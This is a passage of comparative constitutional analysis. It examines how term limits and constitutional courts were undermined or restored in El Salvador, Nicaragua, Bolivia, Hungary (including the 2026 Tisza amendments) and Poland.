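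The distinction between provision and norm is respectable, and the earlier judges had used it too, but it does not allow a text to mean anything. The new reading makes the article nearly useless, because it bars a president only after the second term, while Article 154 was meant to make him leave after the first. The appeal to the people's will would also make the amendment procedure unnecessary, since a chamber could update any rule that it thought voters had outgrown. Hernández (2021), in *The Constitutional Chamber in El Salvador and Presidential Reelection*, counts the ruling as a case of authoritarian populism carried out by judges.

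### From one re-election to no limit

Bukele took leave from the presidency on 1 December 2023 and won the election in February 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote. His party won 54 of the 60 seats in an Assembly it had just made smaller. Most Salvadorans almost certainly wanted him to stay because he had broken the gangs that used to terrorise them, though he did it by jailing tens of thousands of people under emergency powers.

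The ruling still allowed only one consecutive re-election. To go further, New Ideas had to amend the constitution. Article 248 required one Assembly to approve an amendment and the next to ratify it by two-thirds, so that voters had a say in between. In April 2024, days before its term ended, the Assembly approved a change to this procedure, and its successor ratified it in January 2025. A single Assembly can now amend the constitution by a three-quarters vote. The change left the list of subjects that cannot be amended as it was.

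On 31 July 2025 the Assembly used the new procedure to allow unlimited presidential re-election. It also lengthened the term to six years, abolished the runoff, and cut Bukele's current term short so that the next one begins in June 2027. The vote was 57 to 3, and the process took a few hours. Supporters argued that members of the Assembly and mayors could already run as often as they liked, and that voters should decide how long a president stays. Bukele said that most developed countries let their head of government be re-elected indefinitely.

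That comparison leaves out the fact that most of those countries have parliamentary systems, where the legislature can dismiss a prime minister at any time. A president with a fixed six-year term is much harder to remove, which is why presidential systems usually have term limits.

A defender of the amendment could say that alternation survives as long as voters may choose somebody else. Article 248 leaves some room for this argument because it names only the subject of alternation and does not list the articles covered. An independent court might still have rejected the argument, since the Assembly had deleted the rules that enforced alternation. But New Ideas had filled the court that could hear the case.

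Police arrested Anaya in June 2025 for alleged money laundering, days after he called Bukele a dictator on television. Human rights groups regard the arrest as retaliation.

### Nicaragua, Bolivia and the supposed right to re-election

Judges in Nicaragua had set aside a term limit on human rights grounds before the Honduran judges did. In October 2009, Supreme Court judges from the Sandinista party lifted the ban on consecutive terms for President Daniel Ortega, the party's leader, ruling that it treated him unequally compared with other candidates. The ban came from a 1995 amendment, so these judges, unlike the Honduran judges, could claim to be protecting the original constitution. Ortega won again in 2011, and the legislature, which his party controlled, removed the limits from the constitution in 2014.

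In Bolivia, President Evo Morales held a referendum in February 2016 on whether he could run for another term, and 51 per cent voted no. In November 2017 the Constitutional Court let him run anyway, holding that the American Convention protects a politician's right to stand for office and so overrides the term limit. His contested victory in 2019 led to protests, and he resigned under pressure from the army.

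Cerqueira (2020), in *Is there a Human Right to Indefinitely Run for Reelection?*, objected that courts were using human rights treaties to rewrite constitutional rules that only a constitutional reform should change. Colombia had by then asked the Inter-American Court to settle the question. In an advisory opinion adopted on 7 June 2021 and published on 13 August, the court held that indefinite re-election is not a human right and that a state may prohibit it without breaching the convention (MercoPress, *IACH rules presidential reelection not a human right*, 2021). It also found that allowing indefinite re-election is incompatible with representative democracy (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, *Unlimited Presidential Reelection Violates the Convention and the American Declaration*, 2021).

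The court accepted that people have a right to stand for office but held that a state may limit it for a good reason, such as preventing one person from holding on to power. It reasoned that a president who has already governed for two terms loses relatively little by standing down. Two of the seven judges dissented.

The court defined "indefinite" as more than two consecutive terms. Its opinion therefore completely undercuts the Bolivian ruling. It does less to weaken the complaint against Honduras's lifetime ban, which stopped people from ever serving a second term, although the Honduran judges had replaced that ban with no limit. Three weeks after the opinion was published, the Salvadoran chamber allowed exactly two terms, which is within the court's limit, but the 2025 amendment exceeds it.

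Bolivia's Constitutional Court used the opinion to reverse itself in December 2023, when it held that a president may serve only two terms, consecutive or not. The ruling kept Morales out of the 2025 election. The new position is better law, but it also suited President Luis Arce, who had fallen out with Morales and wanted control of their party. The judges had also extended their own expired terms. Showing that the court had recovered its independence would require a ruling that hurt the sitting government.

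### Abusive judicial review

Landau and Dixon argue in *Abusive Judicial Review* that it is not unusual for judges to intentionally attack the core of electoral democracy, although constitutional theory usually treats courts as the last defence against a would-be autocrat. Their examples include courts that ban opposition parties, disable legislatures the opposition has won, or abolish term limits. A later chapter, also called *Abusive Judicial Review*, distinguishes a weak form, in which judges uphold what the regime has done, from a strong form, in which judges themselves remove obstacles to the regime. The rulings for Ortega, Morales, Hernández and Bukele all take the strong form.

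In Honduras, even a president with a loyal legislature needed the judges to remove the ban on reelection, because Article 374 left no lawful way to amend it and a politician who proposed an amendment could have lost his seat. A court ruling avoided both problems and needed only a few votes. Embassies also find it harder to condemn a judgment full of citations to human rights treaties.

The weak point in the theory is the word "intentionally", because judges rarely admit to attacking democracy and some may believe what they write. In 2003, Costa Rica's Supreme Court struck down a 1969 amendment that banned presidential re-election, using an argument about rights much like the later ones, yet few people would call that court captured. Its ruling restored the older rule, under which a former president must wait eight years.

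Outsiders can still look at how the judges got their seats, whether they decided more than the case required, and what term limit, if any, they left in place. The Honduran chamber does badly on all three. The Salvadoran chamber left one limit, which lasted until the governing party had the votes to remove it.

These cases bear on whether courts should have the power to review constitutional text. A court that may set aside an amendment for violating deeper principles can, once captured, set aside a term limit on the same grounds. Honduras is the clearest example. An eternity clause doesn't prevent this, because it restricts how the constitution is amended, not how judges interpret it. Allowing judges to review only new amendments, and never the original text, would help a little, because a ruling like the Honduran one would then be openly unlawful.

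But taking away the courts' power to annul parts of the constitution would not have preserved the Salvadoran term limit, because the chamber never claimed to use that power. It only interpreted Article 152, and every court that decides constitutional cases has to interpret the constitution.

The limits failed earlier, once the legislature could remove the judges who enforced them. In El Salvador, no majority could lawfully abolish alternation in the presidency, but 64 members of the Assembly could dismiss all five of the judges protecting it in one evening, and only those judges had the authority to stop the dismissal.

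## Hungary: amendments that overrode the court, and their use by a new majority in 2026

El Salvador's governing party broke the rules for dismissing judges, but Hungary's did not need to, because the Hungarian constitution has no unamendable provisions and two-thirds of the single-chamber parliament can amend any article without a referendum. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democrat ally won 263 of 386 seats and began to rewrite the rules of the Constitutional Court. In April 2026 a new party, Tisza, won a two-thirds majority and used the same procedure against the people Fidesz had put in office.

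### How Fidesz remade the court

The court dated from the negotiated end of communist rule and had eleven judges. A committee with one member from each parliamentary party nominated the judges, and parliament elected each of them by a two-thirds vote, so government and opposition had to agree on names. In the summer of 2010, Fidesz amended the constitution to make the committee reflect the parties' shares of seats. Fidesz could then nominate and elect judges alone.

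The first open conflict was about severance pay. Parliament put a 98 per cent tax on payments above two million forints (roughly €7,000) to departing public employees and backdated it to the start of 2010. It had already amended the constitution to allow retroactive taxes on income that offended good morals. In October 2010 the court annulled the tax anyway, reasoning that money the law entitles someone to receive is not immoral income. On the same day the leader of the Fidesz group in parliament proposed taking tax cases away from the court. Parliament did so in November and passed the tax again, this time backdated five years.

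Judges could now annul a budget or tax law only if it violated the right to life and human dignity, data protection, freedom of conscience and religion, or rights tied to citizenship. In May 2011 they still struck down the tax's application to earlier years, relying on human dignity. Parliament kept the restriction in its new constitution for as long as public debt exceeded half of national income, so for Hungary it would last indefinitely.

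In 2011 parliament added four seats to the court, bringing it to fifteen, and that summer elected five judges to fill them and an existing vacancy. It lengthened judges' terms from nine years to twelve and took over the choice of the court's president, whom the judges had previously elected from among themselves. It later dropped the rule that constitutional judges retire at 70. The new constitution, the Fundamental Law, passed in April 2011 on the governing parties' votes and took effect in January 2012. Before then, anyone could ask the court to review a law. Afterwards, an opposition that wanted a review needed the support of a quarter of the members of parliament or had to persuade the ombudsman to request one.

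### Three rulings and the Fourth Amendment

In Decision 61/2011, the judges first considered whether they could review constitutional amendments. The case concerned the amendments behind the 98 percent tax and the court's loss of jurisdiction. According to the legal scholar Tímea Drinóczi's summary in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), the judges held that they could check only procedure. But they also warned parliament against abusing its power to amend, and set out arguments that a bolder court could have used later.

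Court capture does not explain this refusal, because only two of the judges who ruled in July 2011 had been appointed under the new nomination rule. The judges had no unamendable article to apply, and unlike the Indian judges, they would not derive a limit from the rest of the text.

Fidesz then gave them an opportunity when, in the last days of 2011, parliament passed a separate document, the Transitional Provisions of the Fundamental Law. Much of it had nothing to do with a transition. For instance, it set rules for recognising churches and let the official who administered the courts move cases between courts. When critics doubted that the document was part of the constitution, parliament amended the Fundamental Law to declare that it was.

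In Decision 45/2012, the judges annulled the permanent rules parliament had adopted, because the Fundamental Law had authorised it to adopt only rules for moving from the old constitution to the new one. The Colombian court had reasoned similarly when it treated the scope of the amending power as a question of competence. The Hungarian judges could say that they were not reviewing the content of the rules, although they had to read it to decide whether the rules were transitional.

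Parliament responded on 11 March 2013 by passing the Fourth Amendment by 265 votes to 11. The amendment wrote into the Fundamental Law many of the rules that the judges had annulled, including those on churches and on moving cases between courts. It also added rules that the judges had struck out of ordinary statutes, such as penalties for sleeping rough, a narrow definition of the family, and a ban on election advertising on commercial television and radio.

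The amendment also repealed every ruling the court had made before the Fundamental Law took effect. The rulings kept their legal consequences, so annulled statutes stayed void, but two decades of case law lost its authority. The judges limited the effect in June 2013 by holding that they could still use the old reasoning where the old and new texts matched.

The part of the Fourth Amendment that mattered most in 2026 was a new limit in Article 24(5), which allows the court to review the Fundamental Law and its amendments only for compliance with the procedural requirements for making them. The ombudsman challenged the Fourth Amendment, and in May 2013, in Decision 12/2013, a majority of the court applied the new limit to the amendment itself. Although the judges added that fundamental rights, EU law and international law still bound parliament, nobody could enforce those duties against an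 amendment.

András Bragyova dissented, arguing that the court should judge the amendment by the constitution as it stood on the day parliament adopted it, when it contained no rule on reviewing amendments. His argument was strong, because under the majority's approach a parliament that fears review can abolish it in the same vote that adopts an amendment. Indian judges had rejected a similar ban on review in Minerva Mills. László Kiss, who also dissented, thought the majority had abandoned the tools the court had developed in 2011 and 2012.

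### Ordinary judges retired at 62

In 2012 Fidesz removed judges from the ordinary courts by lowering their retirement age from 70 to 62. The change forced out 274 judges, about a tenth of the total, and a larger share of court presidents. The Constitutional Court annulled the statute that July, but the president of the republic had already signed most of the dismissals, and the ruling did not reinstate those judges.

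The European Commission then sued, and in November 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Hungary in case C-286/12. The case concerned age discrimination under an employment directive, not judicial independence. The government said it wanted a uniform retirement age across the public service and a better mix of ages among judges. The court accepted both aims but rejected the means. Hungarian judges had expected to serve until 70 and had no time to prepare. The government was also lowering their retirement age to 62 when it was about to raise it to 65 along with the general pension age. Spuller (2026), in *Hungary’s Constitutional Boomerang*, reads the ruling as a lesson in timing, because a state may change retirement ages if it allows a proper transition.

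In March 2013 parliament set judges' retirement age at 65, phased in over ten years, and offered the retired judges reinstatement or compensation. Those who had led courts could not reclaim those positions if someone else now held them. Hungary had complied with the ruling, but the government kept most of its gains in the senior judiciary.

### Would an eternity clause have helped?

Parliament elected two constitutional judges in 2010 and five in 2011 on Fidesz's nomination, filling seven of the court's fifteen seats. The eighth, Imre Juhász, took his seat in April 2013, which gave Fidesz's nominees a majority. The Fourth Amendment came into force that month, and the court upheld it in May. The number of appointees is only a rough guide to how a court will vote, and one of the seven, the former Orbán minister István Stumpf, often voted against the government. But for nearly three years, judges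 elected before the takeover could outvote the new ones, so a written limit on amendments would have had judges willing to enforce it.

In 2011 the judges objected that the constitution gave them no standard for reviewing an amendment. An eternity clause like the Czech one could have provided that standard, and they might then have annulled the restriction on tax cases. A ban on substantive review would also have looked much weaker if the constitution had listed things parliament could not change.

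I doubt it would have saved the court. Fidesz took control through appointments, and each change to the appointment rules looked ordinary. Many democracies have constitutional courts with fifteen judges, let parliament choose the court's president, or give parties committee places in proportion to their seats. Judges reading a general clause about democracy or the rule of law could easily have upheld all of these changes, as the German court has upheld every amendment it has reviewed. They would have seen the danger in the new nomination rule only by looking at who held two-thirds of the seats.

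Fidesz also replaced the constitution, and a new constitution need not repeat the old one's protections. As a safeguard, the old text had since 1995 required a four-fifths majority in parliament to settle the procedure for drafting a new one. Some lawyers thought this rule had lapsed years earlier, but Fidesz settled the matter in July 2010 by repealing it with a two-thirds vote. This is a simple example of the two-step problem.

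Once captured, the court could give the government what it lacked the votes to enact. Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015, and in November 2016 it narrowly failed to amend the Fundamental Law to protect Hungary's constitutional identity, a protection it wanted to use against EU law. Weeks later, in Decision 22/2016, the court found that the Fundamental Law already contained such an identity. Fidesz added the protection to the text in 2018, after winning back its majority. While it lacked that majority, it needed the votes of LMP, a small green party, to elect four new judges, so for a while the two-thirds threshold worked as its designers had intended.

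### A new majority and two amendments

Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in April 2026 with 53 per cent of the vote, according to Uitz (2026), in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*. Hungary's electoral system gives the winner a large bonus in seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the result almost mirrored 2022, when Fidesz won 68 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the vote.

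The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, faced Fidesz appointees in the presidency, the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service and the top posts in the judiciary. Spuller counted five ways in which Fidesz or officials it had chosen could bring a new law before the court. A Budget Council could also veto the budget, and the president may dissolve a parliament that has not passed one by the end of March (Gizińska, 2026, *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*). A government with an ordinary majority would have had to work around these officials, as Poland's has since 2023, but Magyar had the votes to amend the constitution.

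Parliament passed the 16th Amendment in June. It limits a prime minister to eight years in office and counts past service, so Orbán, who served for twenty years, cannot return to the post. It also lets the state take back control of foundations to which Orbán's governments had transferred universities and other public assets.

The Fidesz majority had elected President Tamás Sulyok in 2024, and Magyar had repeatedly told him to resign. On 29 May Sulyok asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, to assess the dispute, according to Infostart's *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság* (2026). He also asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament may use an amendment to end an official's term. The answer would also have determined whether parliament could end the judges' own terms. Seven judges asked to withdraw because of a conflict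 of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda, according to the constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026).

The 17th Amendment passed on 13 July by 139 votes to six, with Fidesz boycotting, according to Šaravanja (2026), in *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*. A sentence in its closing provisions ended President Sulyok's term the day after the amendment took effect, and he left office on 19 July. His successor serves until a new constitution comes into force, or for five years at most. The amendment also abolished the Budget Council's veto, reduced the number of subjects on which legislation needs a two-thirds vote, and barred anyone who has sat in parliament for twelve years from standing again.

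For the Constitutional Court, it restored many of the rules from before 2010 but not all of them:

| Rule | Before Fidesz's changes | Under Fidesz | Since the 17th Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination of judges | Parties have equal weight | A two-thirds majority can act alone | A two-thirds majority can act alone |
| Number of judges | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| Length of term | Nine years | Twelve years | Nine years, with no re-election |
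| Retirement age | 70 | None | 70 |
| Choice of court president | The judges | Parliament | The judges |
| Review of budget and tax laws | Full | Only on a few grounds | Full |
| Review of amendments | No rule in the text | Procedure only | Procedure only |

### The August rulings

Fidesz and the Christian Democrats held 52 seats, two more than they needed to bring a challenge. They asked the court to annul the end of Sulyok's term, the rule on the foundations, the twelve-year limit for members of parliament, and the retirement age for constitutional judges. Fourteen of the fifteen judges had joined the court under Fidesz.

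Their main obstacle was the limit that Fidesz itself had written into Article 24(5). They tried to get around it by arguing that the challenged texts were not really constitutional rules. In their view, a constitution lays down general rules for the future, so a text that dismisses one president or winds up particular foundations is a decision about specific people or organizations, and parliament cannot turn it into an amendment by calling it one.

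The judges rejected all four petitions in August without examining the merits. Article 24(5) allows them to review only procedure, and they would have had to study a provision's content to decide whether it is general enough or has a proper purpose. In the first ruling, which the daily Népszava reported on 14 August, the majority wrote that the argument about the foundations was in effect a request to review content, whatever the petitioners called it.

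Several judges who agreed with the result disliked the amendments. András Patyi wrote that as a scholar he doubted that some of them were constitutional, but that as a judge he had no power to review them. Balázs Schanda criticised the limit on standing for parliament and the treatment of sitting judges. Ildikó Hörcherné Marosi compared Tisza's haste to Fidesz's in 2011.

The dissenters relied on Decision 45/2012, in which the court had examined whether a text that parliament called constitutional really belonged to the constitution. Péter Polt, the court's president and for many years Orbán's chief prosecutor, argued that the judges should do so again. Attila Horváth thought the amending power was limited by Hungary's historical constitution, including the medieval doctrine of the Holy Crown, and by the constitutional identity that the court had announced in 2016. Drinóczi observes on Verfassungsblog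 that lawyers had first made arguments like these to restrain Fidesz, and that the dissenters were now using them to protect what Fidesz had built.

The dissenters' precedent does not fit the 2026 case well. In 2012 the judges could rely on a text that allowed parliament to pass only transitional rules. In 2026 parliament had used the regular amendment procedure, and no text limited what an amendment could contain. Polt would have had to ask the court to invent a limit, as the Indian judges did, despite Hungary's express ban on substantive review.

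The judges may have followed the law against the party that appointed them, but they also had practical reasons to rule as they did. Drinóczi calls the majority's approach the safer and more convenient one. Tisza could have answered an annulment with another amendment, as Fidesz did in 2013, and prominent figures were already urging it to remove most of the court. The rulings are weak evidence that a legal limit can hold against those in power, because the law and the judges' interest in keeping their seats favored the same outcome.

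### Who left the court, and who replaced them

Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes de la Corte* (2026), a story from the Spanish agency EFE, reports that five judges left the court because they were over 70. Hungarian reports correctly give the number as four. The fifth judge, Csaba Hende, a former Fidesz defence minister, left in July. Origo's *Reformtervek, átalakulás és a Sólyom László által megteremtett joggyakorlat* (2026) explains that the amendment bars anyone who may not stand for parliament from the court, and that Hende had served too long in parliament to stand again.

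Polt, Mária Haszonicsné Ádám, Miklós Juhász and Zoltán Lomnici left on 1 September, according to both Origo and Népszava. Origo also reports that judges over 70 had to leave on the first day of the month after the amendment took effect, which would seem to mean 1 August, since Sulyok's term ended on 19 July. But Polt was still writing a dissent in the middle of August, which supports the later date.

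On 27 July parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a law professor, to Hende's seat by 138 votes to six (Népszava's *Sonnevend Pált megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság tagjának* (2026)). The speed of his election reminded critics of Orbán's methods, according to HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026). On 15 September parliament elected five more judges, each by 137 votes to six: Chronowski, András György Kovács, Miklós Ligeti, Árpád Gábor Orosz and Zsolt Szomora. Four replaced the judges who had left that month, and the fifth was elected to the seat of Ágnes Czine, whose twelve-year term ran out on 25 November.

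Fidesz walked out before the September vote. The far-right party Mi Hazánk stayed and nominated five candidates, but the parliamentary committee rejected them, according to ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026). At her hearing, Chronowski said that if she annulled a law as a judge, she would see it as proof that the constitutional transformation had succeeded. Two months earlier she had defended Sulyok's removal in print. She may well prove independent, but a majority that elects people who have publicly defended its actions gives its opponents reason to doubt their independence.

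On 2 November the judges elected Sonnevend their president for three years. He received eleven votes to one, with two abstentions, according to Infostart's *Patyi András is kapott voksot az Alkotmánybíróság elnökválasztásán* (2026). Because Czine still held her seat, at most five of the fifteen judges had been elected under Tisza, so at least six of Sonnevend's votes came from judges elected under Fidesz. Sonnevend had criticised Fidesz's use of amendments for years. 444's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság elnöke, a testület iránti bizalom helyreállítását ígéri* (2026) mentions a 2015 study he wrote with two colleagues, whose title translates as "The constitution as an instrument of everyday party politics".

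With Czine gone, judges elected under Fidesz still hold nine of the fifteen seats. EFE counted five of them who will turn 70 within two years. If that is correct, Tisza could have chosen eleven of the fifteen judges by 2028, well before the next regular election. Tisza may need about two years to gain a majority on the court, compared with almost three for Fidesz.

### Restoration or repetition

Supporters of the amendments start from the purpose of fixed terms, which normally protect officials from dismissal so that they can check the government without fear. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) argues that, because the protection serves this purpose, officials who spent years helping a government escape its limits cannot use it to stop those limits from being restored. The committee, a human rights organisation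 that had long criticised Orbán, relies on a Venice Commission opinion from March 2026 about Polish judges, which accepts that security of tenure may give way when a state restores the rule of law.

They also answer the objection that parliament should have impeached Sulyok. The Constitutional Court decides impeachments, and the Helsinki Committee did not trust judges chosen by Fidesz to decide this one fairly. If every lawful way of removing an official depends on a captured court, insisting on the normal procedure helps keep the capture in place.

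Tisza also gave up some power, which Fidesz had rarely done. The Constitutional Court can again annul the government's tax and budget laws and choose its own president. The limit on prime ministers will apply to Magyar too. The president of the republic must now choose the president of the Kúria, the supreme court, from at most three candidates proposed by judges. Tisza packed the Constitutional Court less thoroughly than it could have. In May Spuller had suggested enlarging it to twenty judges and lowering the retirement age to 65.

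The way Tisza passed the 17th Amendment is much harder to defend. The Venice Commission's opinion on Poland set conditions for early removals: clear public reasons, broad consultation, no disproportionate harm to the people removed, and independent selection of their successors. The government allowed five days for public comments, although the Helsinki Committee reads Hungarian law as requiring at least eight. The draft's explanatory note justified removing the head of state with little more than a statement that the public had lost trust in him. The Helsinki Committee wanted a detailed account of what each official had done wrong, partly to make it harder for a later majority to cite the amendment as a precedent.

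The twelve-year limit on members of parliament has the weakest justification. Gizińska reports that it bars 22 of the 52 Fidesz members from standing again. It will affect Tisza, a new party, much later. Tisza had not announced the limit before the election, and nobody has explained how it restores the rule of law. The Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi, in Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026), calls the whole package political revenge, which is a reasonable description of the term limit but unfair to the parts that strengthen the court.

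Chronowski's defence of Sulyok's removal shows how close the two methods are. She points out that the Fundamental Law already contained provisions ending the terms of particular officials, which Fidesz had used to remove the data protection commissioner and András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, who had criticised its judicial reforms. European courts ruled against Hungary in both cases. She argues that those removals damaged the rule of law and that Sulyok's helps to restore it. She may be right, but the distinction depends on the purpose of the removal, and every government claims a good purpose.

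The retirement age raises a similar problem. Restoring a limit of 70 that had existed for two decades is easier to justify than introducing one of 62. Constitutional judges also serve fixed terms, so Spuller doubts that the directive behind case C-286/12 covers them. But the four judges had about seven weeks' notice, and the EU court had objected mainly to how abruptly Fidesz made its change.

Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, think that removing four judges by age did too little and targeted the wrong people. They would have ended the term of every judge elected without meaningful opposition support and let the opposition take part in choosing replacements. This test depends on how a judge was chosen rather than on age, so it fits the reason for acting. It would probably have spared the judges elected in 2016 with LMP's help, including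 Horváth, so it would not simply have removed the government's opponents. But it would have removed most of the court at once, and would have been safe only if Tisza had first given up the power to fill the seats alone.

Tisza has kept the 2010 nomination rule, which allows any party with two-thirds of the seats to choose constitutional judges by itself, and Article 24(5), which prevents those judges from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. Restoring the old nominating committee, on which parties were equally represented, would have somewhat reduced Tisza's influence over six appointments. Fidesz could use both rules again if it won another two-thirds majority, and recent elections suggest that 53 or 54 per cent of the vote may be enough.

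A new constitution could change both rules. Parliament promised in the preamble to the 17th Amendment to draft one after extensive public consultation. According to Fazekas and colleagues, the government spoke of starting in September, taking a year or more, and finishing with a referendum. The official statement still described the process as planned when a Venice Commission delegation visited Budapest at the end of October. The commission scheduled Sulyok's questions and the government's for its session of 11 and 12 December, according to Sereg (2026), *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*. The commission's opinions are not binding, and Tisza has the votes to adopt a constitution without the opposition, as Fidesz did in 2011.

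## Poland: a court taken over without amending the constitution

Law and Justice (PiS), the national-conservative party of Jarosław Kaczyński, won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, in the October 2015 election. That majority let it pass any statute, but amending the constitution takes two-thirds of the votes in the Sejm, or 307 if everyone attends, which PiS never had in its eight years in power. PiS still gained control of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal within fourteen months of the election without amending the constitution, whereas Fidesz had captured Hungary's Constitutional Court by rewriting Hungary's constitution.

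Poland's 1997 constitution has no eternity clause, but it already contained several protections for the Constitutional Tribunal that Germany added for its own constitutional court only in 2024. Article 194, quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja Wenecka uderza w Nawrockiego. Jednoznaczne stanowisko ws. sędziów TK*, gives the tribunal 15 judges, whom the Sejm elects individually for single nine-year terms. Article 190 makes the tribunal's rulings final and binding on everyone. But the constitution leaves the tribunal's procedure to ordinary statute, and only a statute requires new judges to take an oath before the president. PiS mostly worked through those statutes, though at one point it violated Article 194.

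### Ten judges for five seats

Civic Platform (PO), the centrist party that governed until 2015, broke the rules first. Three judges' terms were due to end on 6 November that year and two more in December. On 8 October, less than three weeks before an election it expected to lose, PO's coalition elected replacements for all five. The outgoing Sejm's term ran until 11 November, so it had a fair claim to the first three seats, but the other two belonged to the next Sejm. TVN24's *Zmiana władzy w TK. Dwa kluczowe kroki. Wyjaśniamy* argues that filling the extra two emboldened PiS, which soon took over the whole tribunal.

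President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, refused to swear in any of the five. In late November the new Sejm declared their elections void, a power the constitution does not give it, and on 2 December it elected five judges of its own. The tribunal was due to rule the next day on the statute under which the first five had been elected in October. Duda swore in four of the new judges that night, before the ruling, and the fifth a few days later, after her seat became vacant.

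In K 34/15, decided on 3 December, the tribunal applied the rule that the Sejm in office when a seat falls vacant fills it. The October elections therefore had a valid legal basis for the three seats that fell vacant in November, but not for the two that fell vacant in December. *The Decision of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal about the Principles and Procedure* (Boy, 2026) quotes the tribunal's view that the statute obliged the president to take the new judges' oaths "forthwith" and that any other reading would breach Article 194. Only the tribunal could settle any doubt he had about whether an election was lawful.

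Under this ruling, three of the seats belonged to PO's judges and two to PiS's. Duda still refused to swear in PO's three, saying that the tribunal already had its 15 judges. Each of those three seats now had two claimants, and Poles call the later ones, chosen by PiS, "doubles". Andrzej Rzepliński, the tribunal's president, assigned cases to the two PiS judges whose seats had been free but not to the doubles, so he had twelve working judges.

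### Judgments the government refused to publish

On 22 December, parliament changed the tribunal's procedure. A full bench now needed 13 judges, up from nine, and a two-thirds majority to annul a statute. The judges had to hear cases in the order they arrived, and a full bench had to wait six months after notifying the parties before it could hear a case.

The tribunal had 12 judges and the quorum was 13, so it could sit as a full bench only if Rzepliński admitted a double. The rule on case order would also have put every new PiS statute, including this one, behind the existing backlog. A legislature that wasn't trying to control its court might adopt either rule, to encourage broad agreement or to stop judges from choosing which cases to hear first. But with only 12 judges, the two rules together would have prevented the tribunal from checking the government for a long time.

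On 9 March 2016 ten of the twelve judges struck down the statute, and the two PiS judges dissented. The majority refused to follow the new procedure while deciding whether it was lawful, relying on Article 195, which makes the tribunal's judges subject only to the constitution. Following the procedure would have let parliament block review of a law through a rule in that same law. The Hungarian judges had accepted this for constitutional amendments three years earlier.

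Prime Minister Beata Szydło's government replied that there was no ruling because the judges had not formed a valid bench, and it refused to print the text in the official journal. The constitution says that rulings take effect on publication and that the government must publish them at once, but nobody can force it to. Parliament passed another statute in July, the judges struck down much of it in August, and the government left that ruling out of the journal too.

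PiS then only had to wait for Rzepliński's term to end, on 19 December 2016. The vice-president, Stanisław Biernat, would ordinarily have run the tribunal until it had a new president, but new statutes let Duda name an acting one. He chose Julia Przyłębska, one of the five judges elected in December 2015. She admitted the three doubles to the bench and on the same day called an assembly of the judges to nominate candidates for the permanent post. Only six judges voted, including the doubles, and Duda appointed her the next day. She sent Biernat on leave for the rest of his term and kept three other judges off cases after the justice minister challenged their 2010 election. As the longer-serving judges' terms ran out, PiS filled their seats in the normal way.

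In October 2020 the tribunal outlawed abortion in cases of severe fetal abnormality, giving PiS a ban it had not managed to get through parliament. After huge protests the government waited three months before publishing the ruling.

### What an eternity clause could have added

If the drafters of the 1997 constitution had made Article 194 unamendable, judges would have had grounds to annul an amendment of it, but PiS never proposed one. PiS violated the existing article by electing judges to three seats that were already taken. The tribunal ruled so at once and needed no further legal authority to do it. But it could not make Duda swear in judges or make Szydło publish a judgment, and a stricter ban on amendments would not have changed that.

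Article 194 already set the number of judges about as plainly as a constitution can, yet neither Duda nor the Sejm's majority hesitated for long. This weakens the argument that eternity clauses also restrain officials through their consciences, although some officials may hesitate longer before attacking a principle that the constitution declares untouchable.

A more detailed constitution might have helped somewhat. If it had specified that judges take office on election, or that a ruling takes effect when the tribunal reads it out, PiS would have had to win over part of the opposition or break the constitution more openly. This would have been true even if two-thirds of the Sejm could amend those rules.

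### What the European courts held

Xero Flor, a company that grows turf, brought the leading case in Strasbourg. It had wanted full compensation for damage that wild animals had done to its turf, and had asked Poland's Constitutional Tribunal to review the rules limiting the amount. In 2017 a panel of five judges closed the tribunal's case without deciding it. One of them, Mariusz Muszyński, had been elected to a seat that was already filled.

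In *Xero Flor w Polsce v. Poland*, on 7 May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held that Muszyński's presence on a five-judge panel had denied the company a hearing by a "tribunal established by law", as Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The Court based this on three findings. The authorities had clearly broken Polish law in appointing him, as K 34/15 showed. The rule they broke was fundamental to the appointment of judges because it protected the Sejm's lawful choice. Finally, no Polish court could have put the matter right, because none had a procedure for removing judges appointed in this way.

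The tribunal declared in June that the judgment did not legally exist in Poland. In November it added that Article 6 did not apply to the tribunal itself.

The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a broader conclusion in December 2025, in case C-448/23. The European Commission had sued over two 2021 rulings in which the tribunal refused to treat the EU court's judgments as binding. ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?* reports that the EU court found both rulings in breach of EU law and held that a member state may not use its constitution to escape EU obligations. It also found that the tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because of the irregular appointments of 2015 and the way Przyłębska became its president. The Strasbourg judgment concerned panels that included a double, but a defect in the choice of president affects more cases because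 the president decides which judges hear each one.

Both judgments confirm what most Polish constitutional lawyers had argued for years, but neither court can remove or replace a judge in Warsaw.

### Repair without the votes

Donald Tusk, a former PO prime minister, returned to power in December 2023 at the head of a coalition with a majority in the Sejm. The coalition lacked the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution, so Tusk could not end appointees' terms by amendment, as Péter Magyar could with Fidesz appointees. It also lacked the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto, so it could not change even the tribunal's procedure over the president's objection. When parliament passed statutes to reform the tribunal in 2024, Duda sent them to the tribunal itself for review.

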